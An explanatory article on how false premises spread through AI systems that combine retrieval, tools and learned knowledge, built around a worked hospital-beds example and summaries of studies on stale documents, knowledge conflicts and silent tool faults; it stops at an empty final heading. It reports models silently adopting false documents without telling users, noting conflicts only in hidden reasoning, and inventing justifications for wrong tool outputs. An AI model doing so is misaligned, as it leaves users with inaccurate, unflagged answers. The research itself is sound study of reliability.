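# Error propagation in AI systems that combine retrieved facts, tools and learned knowledge

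## What does it mean for an error to spread through a system of retrieval, tools and learned knowledge?

Error propagation occurs when a false claim or wrong value passes from where it enters a system into the results that depend on it. Computer engineers described this years before today's AI systems existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes two components, A and B, where B uses what A delivers. When an error inside A reaches the interface, B accepts it as an ordinary input, and B's own output may then be wrong even though nothing in B is broken.

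AI systems that answer questions in several steps have the same structure. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe cascading failure, in which a system produces an intermediate result from weak evidence, then stores it, passes it to a tool or uses it to justify a later decision, and the early error compounds. The final answer can be fluent and include a citation but still be wrong.

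### One question, followed through a system

Such a system is built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on a large amount of it. The model's learned knowledge, which papers often call "parametric knowledge", is whatever it can state from its trained weights alone. This knowledge is limited by the training data, so developers connect the model to other components, such as a search index, a calculator, a database or a store of notes. Together, these parts form a compound system. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines such a system as one that uses several AI components instead of a single model, and credits the term to a 2024 post on the BAIR research blog.

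Suppose someone asks which of two invented cities has more hospital beds per person. City A has 1,200 beds for 400,000 people, or 3.0 per 1,000. City B has 900 beds for 360,000 people, or 2.5 per 1,000. The right answer is City A.

First, a search component compares the question with a collection of documents and copies the best matches into the model's context. The context is all the text the model can use at one step: the question, instructions, documents, tool outputs and its own earlier output. Fetching documents this way before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that RAG makes every response depend on the document collection and on the policy for searching it. Here, the search finds both bed counts and the right population for City A, but for City B it finds an old, undated page that gives the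 population as 240,000.

Next, the model calls a tool, which is a program outside the model that takes a structured request and returns a result. The model sends the figures to a calculator, which divides them correctly and returns 3.0 for City A and 3.75 for City B. The model compares the ratios, writes that City B is better supplied, and links to the pages that gave the figures. Finally, the system saves this conclusion in its memory, where it is available for later tasks.

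If the model chooses such steps itself, the system is an agent. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes the agent's loop as observing, consulting memory, proposing an action, validating it, carrying it out and updating memory. The full record of an agent's steps on one task is called its trajectory.

The old population figure is a third too low, so dividing by it makes the ratio 50% too high. Whether this changes the answer also depends on the other city. With 900 beds, City B overtakes City A's 3.0 beds per 1,000 people only if City B's population is taken to be below 300,000. An outdated figure of 330,000 would have given an incorrect ratio of about 2.7 without changing the ranking.

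Experiments with outdated documents give little reason to rely on a good model to know the newer population and disregard the page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected genuine recommendations and rules that official sources had since reversed. A single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 got right without it. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an outdated passage cut performance by at least 20% even when a current one appeared beside it, though it tested older models from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Neither experiment concerned hospital beds, but an old population figure is the same kind of information, genuine and once correct but no longer applicable.

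### Valid, faithful and true

The system made no mistake in the steps from the calculator onwards. To explain why, we need to distinguish three properties. A step is valid if its output follows from its input. A claim is faithful if it agrees with the evidence given for it, whether or not that evidence is true. A claim is true if it agrees with the facts.

| Step after retrieval | Output | Valid step | Faithful claim | True claim |
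|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation for City A | 3.0 beds per 1,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Calculation for City B | 3.75 beds per 1,000 | yes | yes | no |
| Comparison | City B is better supplied | yes | yes | no |
| Written answer | The same, with links | yes | yes | no |
| Saved note | The same | yes | yes | no |

Researchers who label reasoning steps by hand face this problem. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as locally valid if it follows coherently from the context just before it and adds no unsupported observation or bad inference. But its annotators also mark a step as incorrect if it uses an earlier error as a premise. If a model falsely reports a dog's bark and then picks an answer because of the bark, both the report and the choice are marked incorrect. By that convention the 3.75 would be incorrect too, with the false population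 as its cause. The convention suits a benchmark meant to penalise the use of false premises, but it gives the same mark to a faulty step and to a sound step with a faulty input. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) separates the two by locating an error's origin in a step that had valid inputs but produced a wrong output, and treating an error that an earlier step accounts for as coming from upstream.

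Faithfulness also needs care, because people easily mistake it for truth. *WinSyn* (2026), a method for testing company question-answering systems, scores an answer by splitting it into separate claims and looking for each one in the retrieved text. The score is the number of supported claims, plus half the number of partly supported ones, divided by the total. An answer that listed only the two bed counts and the two populations would score 4/4, because all four figures appear in retrieved pages, even though one is false. *WinSyn* states that its score measures grounding in the evidence, not factual correctness. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) warns that a system can reach high faithfulness while citing the wrong sources.

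A claim can also be true but unfaithful to its source. This would have happened if the model had written "360,000" from its learned knowledge and linked to the old page. *Orbit AI* (2026) notes that, in its own evaluation, a faithful response may be incorrect, and a response with the expected answer may contain claims that the evidence does not support. An answer can also distort a sound source, for instance by dropping a qualifier, and *Verified Misguidance* (2026) measures this separately from the choice of source. If the undated page on City B had instead said "240,000 in 1990" and the model had left out the year, the answer would have been unfaithful, and comparing it with the source could have revealed the omission.

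### Propagation as dependence

An error has spread to a later claim or action if removing the false premise would leave that claim or action unsupported. If "City B has 240,000 people" is removed, the ratio of 3.75 loses its support, and so do the comparison, the written answer and the saved note. The ratio of 3.0 for City A is unaffected.

Suppose the same answer also gives the wrong year for the opening of City A's largest hospital. This second error occurs in the same trajectory, perhaps in the next sentence, but it does not depend on the figure for City B's population and would remain if that figure were removed.

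This test requires removing the premise from every document that states it. If another website repeats the old population, deleting one page still leaves the claim with apparent support. The test also concerns whether a conclusion is supported, not whether it is true. With the outdated figure of 330,000, the system would have ranked the cities correctly, but only by luck, because its stated reason would have included a false number. Anyone who found the bad figure would have had to redo the ranking.

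Applying the definition to a real trajectory requires knowing which earlier steps each step used. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to record this as a graph, in which each step is a node and an edge connects it to any later step that uses its instruction, result or state. In one case, an agent had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A browsing component fetched a table at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five, when the correct count was six. The table was correct, but the assistant had overlooked the film in tenth place and taken the one below it instead. So the error began at step 16 and spread to step 19, although the chain of dependence goes back to step 12. In the hospital example, the same kind of graph would lead back to the retrieved page, because the page itself was wrong.

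Errors often occur together without one causing another. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs, and they found 381, between seven and eight per run. They counted one error in each run as critical, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed if the steps before it stayed the same and the steps after it were done properly. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 61.9%, while 31.4% persisted to the end. The remaining 6.6% were never repaired but stayed dormant, as when one agent counted four search results as two and no later decision used the count. A list of the mistakes in a run is therefore a poor guide to what went wrong unless it also records what depended on them. These shares come only from failed runs, so they do not show how often agents repair errors in general.

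A conclusion can also rest on two false premises. Suppose the search had also reported 900 beds for City A instead of 1,200, which gives 2.25 per 1,000. Correcting only City B's population would lower its figure to 2.5, still above City A's 2.25. Correcting only City A's beds would raise its figure to 3.0, still below City B's 3.75. The answer is right only when both errors are corrected. Such cases mislead automatic diagnosis. In *AgentEval* (2026), which traces failures back to a root cause, independent failures that met at a single step accounted for 41% of the wrong attributions.

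### Loud or silent, random or systematic

How far an error spreads depends a good deal on whether anything marks it as an error. A loud failure produces a signal, such as an error message or a report that a server did not reply in time, while a silent failure is a wrong result in the expected format with no such signal. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) sets three conditions for a silent failure: the tool call appears to succeed, the returned information is inadequate for the task, and nobody tells the agent or the user. In the paper's example, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records". The paper uses the term "silent amplification" for this change from a harmless limit on the size of a reply to a false claim about completeness.

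(The older engineering literature uses the phrase differently. For Avižienis and colleagues a silent failure is one in which the component delivers nothing at all. Their term for a wrong result without a warning would be an unsignaled content failure.)

In the tests of *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents never passed an error message on as a value in a later tool call, but when the failed tool returned a plausible wrong value instead, they reused it in 42.2% of cases. An error message does not look like a population or a price, so a failure that produces one seldom spreads as a false figure. It can still spread in other forms. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) records an incident in which a logging bug saved a web server's error page among the material for a news digest. A language model later in the process wrote it up as an industry analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing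 AI models, and the user received it as routine news.

A random error varies from one attempt to the next. If a model misreads a figure in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, at least two out of three attempts will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases, so a majority vote helps. A systematic error recurs whenever the conditions are the same. The search index that supplied the incorrect figure of 240,000 for City B today will supply it again tomorrow, so repeating the search won't expose the error.

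This distinction is independent of the other one. An expired password causes a loud, systematic failure, while a dropped connection causes a loud and usually random one. A chance misreading is silent and random. The old population figure is silent and systematic, so it can become a consistent error, meaning a false claim that agrees with everything else in the system at that point. Only the model's learned knowledge might contradict it, if that knowledge includes the newer figure and the model uses it. Comparing repeated answers will not reveal the error. The system may also not signal any uncertainty. A compliance assistant that Xia and colleagues use as an illustration searches again when the retrieved passages do not cover the question, but in the hospital example the search has found every figure needed.

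### Why ordinary software safeguards do not react

Programmers have long protected software against bad inputs, and compound systems use the same protections. A program raises an exception when it cannot complete an operation, for example because a file is missing or a divisor is zero. A type check rejects a word where the program needs a number. Agents also check tool calls against a schema, which lists the fields a request must contain and their types. Xu describes this as a test that a proposed action must pass before the system executes it.

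All of these concern form. The request to divide 900 by 240,000 contains two positive whole numbers, and the result is an ordinary decimal, so the calculation goes ahead. It would have stopped if the page had given the population as "unknown" or zero. Checking the range of the value helps little more, because 240,000 is a reasonable population for a city. To reject it and accept 360,000, the check would already need to contain the population that the system was trying to look up. *AgentEval* lists this error separately as "Correct type but incorrect value".

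The status codes a server uses to report whether it has handled a request have the same limit. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but faulty requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one request. Several ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which in the worst case gave a number 691 times too large. Such a reply is well formed and internally consistent, so inspecting it alone doesn't reveal the error. Dip and colleagues had to send further queries and check whether the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not equals the total. This check catches only faults that make the counts inconsistent, so it would miss an outdated population figure that the database returns to every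 query.

Testing each part separately can also miss the error. The search index returns a page about the right city, the calculator divides correctly, and the model reads both correctly. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) classifies failures based on 150 incident reports, and includes cases where individually correct parts produce incorrect behaviour together. To find the fault in the hospital example, someone would need either a second, independent source for City B's population or a record of which page the figure came from and how old that page was.

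## When retrieved text and learned knowledge disagree, which does the model follow?

In the hospital example, only learned knowledge of the newer population could have contradicted the old page. Researchers call such a disagreement a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) distinguishes three kinds, following a 2024 survey. In a context-memory conflict, the retrieved page gives City B's population as 240,000, but the model learned 360,000 in training. In an inter-context conflict, two retrieved pages give different figures. In an intra-memory conflict, the learned knowledge is inconsistent, so the model answers 360,000 to one wording of the question and 310,000 to another.

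Most experiments concern the conflict between context and learned knowledge, but the other two kinds of conflict complicate it. When documents disagree with each other, their order can affect which one the model follows. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models resolved such conflicts poorly and favoured the earlier evidence. The older models that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* varied more. ChatGPT tended to favour the first passage, PaLM 2 and Llama2-7B tended to favour the last, and the order hardly affected GPT-4.

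Models sometimes change a learned answer even when the evidence they are given supports it. Xie and colleagues had each model answer a question and write out the supporting background, then gave it that background as evidence and asked again. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, ChatGPT changed its answer in 4.7% of cases and Vicuna-33B in 16.6%.

### Why the early experiments seemed to disagree

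In 2021, the problem appeared to be that models ignored retrieved text. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". They tested versions of the language model T5 that they had trained further to answer from retrieved passages. The version trained on search-engine questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the version trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time.

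The main text of Longpre and colleagues does not report that models kept their learned answer in 47% of cases, although later work often summarizes these results with that figure. The closest figure, 47.5%, is the share of invented answers in a sample of 40 that matched neither the original name nor the replacement.

Xie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Instead of swapping one name for another, they asked ChatGPT to write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. When the context contained only this counter-evidence, ChatGPT kept its learned answer in 3.7% of the PopQA cases where it chose one of the two answers. The rate was higher for GPT-4 (8.9%) and PaLM 2 (15.8%).

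They also tried the older method of swapping names on the same models, and the models mostly went back to their learned answers. Swapping a name leaves behind details that fit the original. In one example, London replaced Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA, but the sentence still mentioned the Washington Monument. The models and questions were the same, so the difference must come from the passages, and the most likely explanation is their coherence.

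*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) builds this explanation into a wider theory. If the model is given one document and simply answers, how far it follows the document depends on the document's quality. If the model has already committed to an answer, the outcome depends mostly on how well it learned the fact. If the instructions name the source to use, they outweigh both factors. According to the theory, the 2021 and 2023 experiments both belong to the first situation and differ only in how coherent their passages were.

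The paper's experiments don't test that last claim. Jeripity Venkata put a single false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions, for instance that David Nutter directed an obscure film. Four of the five models followed it in 94% to 100% of cases, however well known the fact was, while Llama 4 Maverick's rate dropped to 72% on the best-known facts. But every sentence had the same blunt form, so coherence never varied, as Jeripity Venkata admits. One of the four contradictions he claims to resolve may not exist, because the reference entry for one of the two opposing works has the identifier of Xie and colleagues' own paper.

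The near-total deference to the false sentence is also less striking because the models would often have answered incorrectly without it. With no document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly.

The evidence for the rest of the theory is better. Models followed the false sentence less often if they had already given their own answer in the previous turn. The rate fell from 99.1% to 85.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 98.4% to 84.0% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate was 94.6% on obscure facts and 71.0% on famous ones, though the paper's discussion wrongly gives 94.6% for the famous ones. Instructions had a larger effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document in 6% of cases, Claude in 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12%, Llama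 in 51% and DeepSeek V3 in 71%.

### What else tips the balance

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of fluent evidence more directly. They gave 31 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about the same fact. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) made every model give the false answer more often. The median rise was 19 percentage points, and the rises ranged from 1 to 57.

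Coherence may not explain all of that rise. In one Pythia model, inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph lowered the share by up to 39 percentage points in several models from other families.

Larger models relied more on learned answers, a trend that Longpre and colleagues had seen in T5. Models also tended to rely more on learned answers about frequently mentioned countries, but only 17 of the 31 models showed this clearly, and Qwen3-32B showed no such trend. Further training after the initial learning from text affected model families differently. It made the Qwen3 models rely less on learned answers and the instruction-following Ministral-3 models rely on them more.

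The wording of the question mattered more than any of these. Asked a plain question about the capital, Qwen3-14B never gave its learned answer. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, it gave that answer 95% of the time, even though the false statement was still in its context. Fouilhé and colleagues fed the models raw text without chat formatting, so the size of the effect may differ in a deployed assistant. Still, a percentage for how often a model follows its context means little without the exact prompt.

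### Tasks and plausible falsehoods

A model can be right to follow its context even when the context is wrong. Someone who asks for a summary of a report, for example, wants what the report contains, including its errors. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) accounted for this in *Task Matters* by varying the task. They first established which answer a model consistently preferred, then wrote tasks that needed only the context, only learned knowledge, or both. One further task asked the model to copy a sentence, and another asked it to answer from a pair of retrieved passages.

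Each task used three kinds of passage: one that agreed with the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. If a model answered that debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the gravity of Mars and the absurd one to a dance party.

On tasks that needed only learned knowledge, GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the accompanying passage. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it absurdly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. On tasks that needed only the passage, the model scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones, because its learned knowledge interfered. Conflict had little effect on copying.

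The fall to 33.7% measures GPT-5.2's failure to set a document aside when asked. It does not show that the model believed falsehoods two times out of three, because Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from datasets in which one question has several acceptable answers, and some of those answers may be true. GPT-5.5 did far better at setting documents aside in Jeripity Venkata's test, but there the false answer was a randomly chosen name in a single sentence, and the instructions warned of errors. The models also differ, so these two results cannot show which change explains the improvement.

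Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested newer models on claims that were false according to the benchmark's answer key. They kept 86 questions on health, economics and psychology that GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro each answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then generated documents supporting a wrong option. The models adopted the documents' answer in most cases, with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 resisting most often. They resisted best on FaithEval, an older test whose false claims are often obviously absurd.

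Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document contradicted what the model had learned. Luo and colleagues distinguish silent adoption, in which the answer follows the document without comment, from flagged adoption, in which the response mentions the conflict but still follows the document. Silent adoption was more common. In Gemini and the two open-weight models, the conflict often appeared in the reasoning text but not in the answer, which is the only part many users see.

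In a second experiment, the models had to use the false document for a realistic task, such as drafting a leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The models rated plausibility themselves, and a specialist might rate it differently. The pattern is still discouraging for errors like the outdated population, because 240,000 is a plausible figure.

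### Two opposite errors

When a retrieved document conflicts with what a model has learned, the model can adopt a false document over a correct learned answer, or keep a false learned answer despite a true document. Longpre and colleagues reduced the second error by adding altered passages to the training data, with the substituted name as the right answer. On the training questions, the original answer's share of all original and substituted answers fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on genuine passages with unfamiliar answers also rose by 7.1 points. But this training rewards a model for repeating whatever the passage contains, which leads to errors when the passage is false.

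Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show mathematically why one fixed setting can't cure both errors. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token *y*. Let *p*₀(*y*) be that probability without the document and *p*₁(*y*) the probability with it. Several methods for making a model heed its context combine the two:

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1−τ) × *p*₁(*y*)^τ

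Here τ is the weight on the document. At τ = 0 the document has no influence, at τ = 1 it has its normal influence, and above 1 the method amplifies that influence.

Suppose the document gives a false population, and the model's odds on the true one are 4 without the document and 1/4 with it. At τ = 1.5 the odds become 4^(−0.5) × (1/4)^1.5 = 1/16, so the method has turned 4 to 1 against the truth into 16 to 1 against. If the document is right and the learned answer is wrong, the two starting odds swap and the result is 16 to 1 in favour of the truth. The formula strengthens good and bad corrections equally because it doesn't depend on which source is right.

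Jiang and colleagues therefore vary τ from token to token. They set it above 1 when the document makes the model more certain of its next token, and below 1 otherwise. On questions where the document was wrong and the learned answer was right, the share of exactly correct answers rose from below 6% to between 16% and 33%, though most answers were still wrong. Accuracy did not fall on questions where the document was right and the learned answer was wrong. Certainty is an imperfect sign of truth, because a fluent but false document can also raise it.

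The preference also seems to have a simple form inside the model. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that moving a model's internal activations along a single direction could shift it between its learned answer and the context. A direction found using simple factual conflicts also worked for retrieved documents, memory and rule following. They interpret it as a general preference for outside information, so adjusting it changes how much the model relies on that information but does not help it tell true documents from false ones.

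An instruction to trust the context also makes the model more likely to follow the document over its learned answer. The table shows the number of wrong final answers under three policies, assuming that, over 1,000 questions, the document is wrong on 100, the learned answer is wrong on 200, and these errors are independent.

| Document | Learned answer | Questions | Wrong if the model always follows the document | Wrong if it follows the document in 3 of 4 conflicts | Wrong if it always follows learned knowledge |
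|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 720 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 80 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 180 | 0 | 45 | 180 |
| wrong | wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **100** | **125** | **200** |

Under these assumptions, "always trust the document" is the best of the three policies, but it still replaces 80 correct answers with false ones. The ranking depends on how often the documents are wrong. If they were wrong on 300 questions instead of 100, always following them would give 300 wrong answers, while relying on learned knowledge would still give 200. The success of "use your own knowledge" in Jeripity Venkata's test also depended on the documents, all of which contained a randomly substituted answer. With accurate, up-to-date documents, the instruction would have made the models discard corrections they needed.

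A model that could always recognise the right source would give only 20 wrong answers. To get close to that number, a system needs information about the particular document or fact, such as the page's date, rather than a different average level of trust in retrieved text.

### When nothing disagrees

No policy that chooses between the two sources can answer the remaining 20 questions correctly. Some of them may not produce a conflict, because the model may have learned the same falsehood that appears in the document. If the old page on City B, or a copy of it, was in the training data, the model's learned knowledge will seem to confirm the retrieved figure. Asking the model to check the page against its own knowledge then increases confidence in the figure without adding any information.

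Such overlap can be far more common than in the table, which assumes that the two sources' errors are independent. With the same error rates, all 100 of the document's errors could fall on questions that the model had also learned wrongly. Even a perfect choice between the two sources would then leave 100 wrong answers instead of 20.

The table also rests on the assumption that the model always has an answer of its own. Often it has none, so it has nothing to weigh against a false document. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some small models which seemed to defer to the context on questions about authors had never learned the authors. They scored 0% even without any false statement. Such gaps are normal in a compound system, since retrieval is there largely to fill them.

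Experiments on knowledge conflict reveal little about what a model does when it doesn't know the right answer, because they require a conflict between the retrieved text and what the model has learned. Luo and colleagues kept only questions that their models could answer, Xie and colleagues discarded questions that a model answered with "unknown", and Jiang and colleagues left out cases in which both sources were wrong.

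A model can keep a false learned answer despite retrieving a correct document if another retrieved page repeats the falsehood. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4 on learned answers that included both right and wrong ones. When they showed it one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, it kept the answer in 65.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% when all the evidence contradicted it. In the hospital example, a model that had learned 240,000 might therefore keep that figure even if the search found both the old page and the current one.

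## Do models notice when a tool returns a wrong result?

Tools, like retrieved pages, can introduce false premises. Suppose the agent in the hospital example gets City B's population from a statistics database instead of a web page. This step can go wrong in four ways. The agent may choose the wrong tool, such as one that returns the population of the surrounding region. It may choose the right tool but give it a wrong argument (a value the tool needs, such as the city's name) and get another city's figure. The database may be down and return an error. Or the agent may make the right call and still receive the wrong figure, 240,000.

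An agent's own mistakes may or may not trigger an error. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists faults that include calls to tools that do not exist and text passed where a tool needs a number. Type and schema checks usually reject both, but they accept the name of the wrong city. The same list includes a tool that reports success without changing anything. Agents can also make mistakes when every call works. Soni's *ToolFailBench* checks whether agents skip a tool they need, ignore what it returned or add unsupported claims after the call.

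### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) studied silent errors with a deliberately faulty calculator. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave five models each problem with the calculator's output. In the faulty version, they changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so 25 might become 21, 205 or −25.

With the broken calculator, the models' accuracy fell as much as 47% below their best accuracy without one. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) calls this "value inversion", when misleading tool results leave an agent worse off than no results. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

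When the models reasoned step by step, adding a short warning that the tool could give incorrect answers, with a request to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 was already at 86% and gained three points.

In another test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was correct half the time. Here the warning made the smaller models reject many correct results as well. Models spotted errors more easily in problems they could solve themselves, although the larger ones also caught most errors in problems they had failed to solve. They rejected far fewer wrong outputs when the correct answer was above a million. Arithmetic is a favourable case because a model can redo the calculation, whereas it can't work out a fact such as the population of a city.

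### Errors with and without a message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) studied the question in longer tasks rather than single calculations. It used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated environments, such as file systems and travel-booking services, run as ordinary programs. The tasks had a median of five user requests each. Six models were tested: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3.

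Kraishan put a layer of software between the agent and its tools that could introduce one of four faults. A call could time out, a tool could disappear, or a parameter could be renamed so that the tool rejected the call. All three produced an error message. The fourth fault, silent corruption, let the call succeed but altered the result, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. The error in City B's old population, which was a third too low, would fall within that range. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally.

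Each model ran every task twice under each of the four faults and twice with no fault, which makes 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials tested an extra instruction in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a run without a fault |
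|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The rates for the different types of explicit error were within a percentage point of each other, even though these errors called for quite different responses. This suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message.

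Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of the trials with a corrupted value, but they also did so in 26.8% of the trials in which the call had succeeded and nobody had altered the result (first row). Some of the reports after a corrupted value would therefore have occurred anyway. If agents raise unfounded complaints equally often when a value is corrupted, the corruption itself prompted a report in only about 44% of the trials that would otherwise have passed without one. For explicit errors, the same calculation gives 88%. The 58.8% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.7% to 71.2%.

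These rates depend on how noticing is measured. Kraishan had another language model judge whether the agent had noticed anything wrong, based on the tool call, its result and what the agent said next. The judge wasn't told whether there was a fault, and for trials without one, it examined a call from the middle of the run. Kraishan also coded 100 trials by hand. The original scheme had a separate category for agents that saw an anomaly and explained it away, but Kraishan and the judge often disagreed about it. With only two categories, they agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials both had coded. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69. An agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counted as not having noticed.

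### Noticing, replanning and recovering

An agent that fails after a fault may have missed the problem, or noticed it and found no way around it. Better checking would help in the first case, and a substitute tool would help in the second. Kraishan therefore measured noticing, replanning and recovery separately. An agent noticed a fault if it treated the result as a problem. It replanned if its next action used a different tool or different arguments from the failed one. It recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a run of the same model and task without a fault.

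Agents can also recover without noticing the error. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, researchers started with successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. They replaced one important tool result with a wrong one and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Of the runs they judged, 87.5% still reached the right answer, and 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Later searches could supply the correct fact, and the models may have known some answers already, so a correct final answer is weak evidence that an agent noticed the error.

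In Kraishan's trials, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard models from the same families, but replanned 10.4 points more often. They did not recover more often; the estimated difference was −2.4 points, with an interval from −9.3 to +4.5.

Both differences need some caution, because Qwen3 showed the clearest gap in noticing and was the only family with a reliable difference in replanning. The measure of noticing may also disadvantage reasoning models if they identify a discrepancy in their reasoning but leave it out of their message, as Luo and colleagues found with conflicting documents. The definition of replanning is a problem for silent faults because an agent that accepts a false value and goes on to its next call has also changed its action.

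The experiment can't show whether silent corruption reduced recovery. The recovery rate with corruption was 60.4%, close to the rates for timeouts and renamed parameters. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because models choose their words and actions partly at random. The gap of 2.9 points is well within the variation expected between runs. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

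This measure of recovery would also miss the error in the hospital example. Kraishan compared the state of files, bookings and accounts, but a wrong value that an agent only reads may change its answer to the user without changing any of these. An agent that looked up 240,000 and reported the wrong city would leave the database unchanged and count as fully recovered.

Noticing a fault was at best modestly associated with recovering from it. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it were more likely to recover, but this association weakened when Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

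### When a warning helps

In the additional 480 trials, the prompt told Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. This made no measurable difference. The rate of noticing rose by 0.6 percentage points for the standard version and 2.5 for the reasoning version, and both increases could be due to chance. For corrupted values, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

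Kraishan suggests that the 2024 warning worked because those models judged a single output on request, whereas these agents had to notice an anomaly while carrying out a plan. The two experiments differ in other ways. The 2024 prompt said that the tool could be wrong, but the 2026 prompt only asked for a check. The calculator tasks also gave the model everything it needed to verify the answer, and the largest gains on those tasks came when the model had to solve the problem, not when it judged the output.

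Another test by Sun, Min and colleagues counts against the single-output explanation. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to accept or reject single outputs from two parts of a simulated household robot, one that recognised objects and one that planned movements. Adding a similar warning to the prompt changed the detection score by between −2 and +6 points out of 100 across eight comparisons, and by no more than one point in most of them.

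Warnings can also help in the middle of a task. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a set of tasks in which one tool's output feeds the next and the agent has to take an action such as sending an email. In one condition, a tool returned a well-formed but wrong result on the first call and worked normally afterwards, so repeating the call would have fixed the error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks when the tools worked correctly and 5.75% with this fault. A prompt that alerted it to possible failures raised its completion rate with the fault to 27.75%. The same prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 6.75% to 43.25%, but MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%.

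Claude's gain may come from handling failures it had already noticed rather than from better detection, because the same prompt raised its success after temporary explicit errors from 49.0% to 75.5%. Gemini gained only 5.5 points on explicit errors, so better detection is a more likely explanation for its gain. Detection also depends on the kind of error. For example, Zhu and colleagues describe a silent fault that produces a negative stock count, which is obviously impossible, unlike a price that is 30% too high.

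Each of these experiments changed more than one factor at a time. Together they are consistent with the view that a warning helps most when the model can check the result, either by doing the calculation itself or because the value is absurd.

### Whether there was anything to notice

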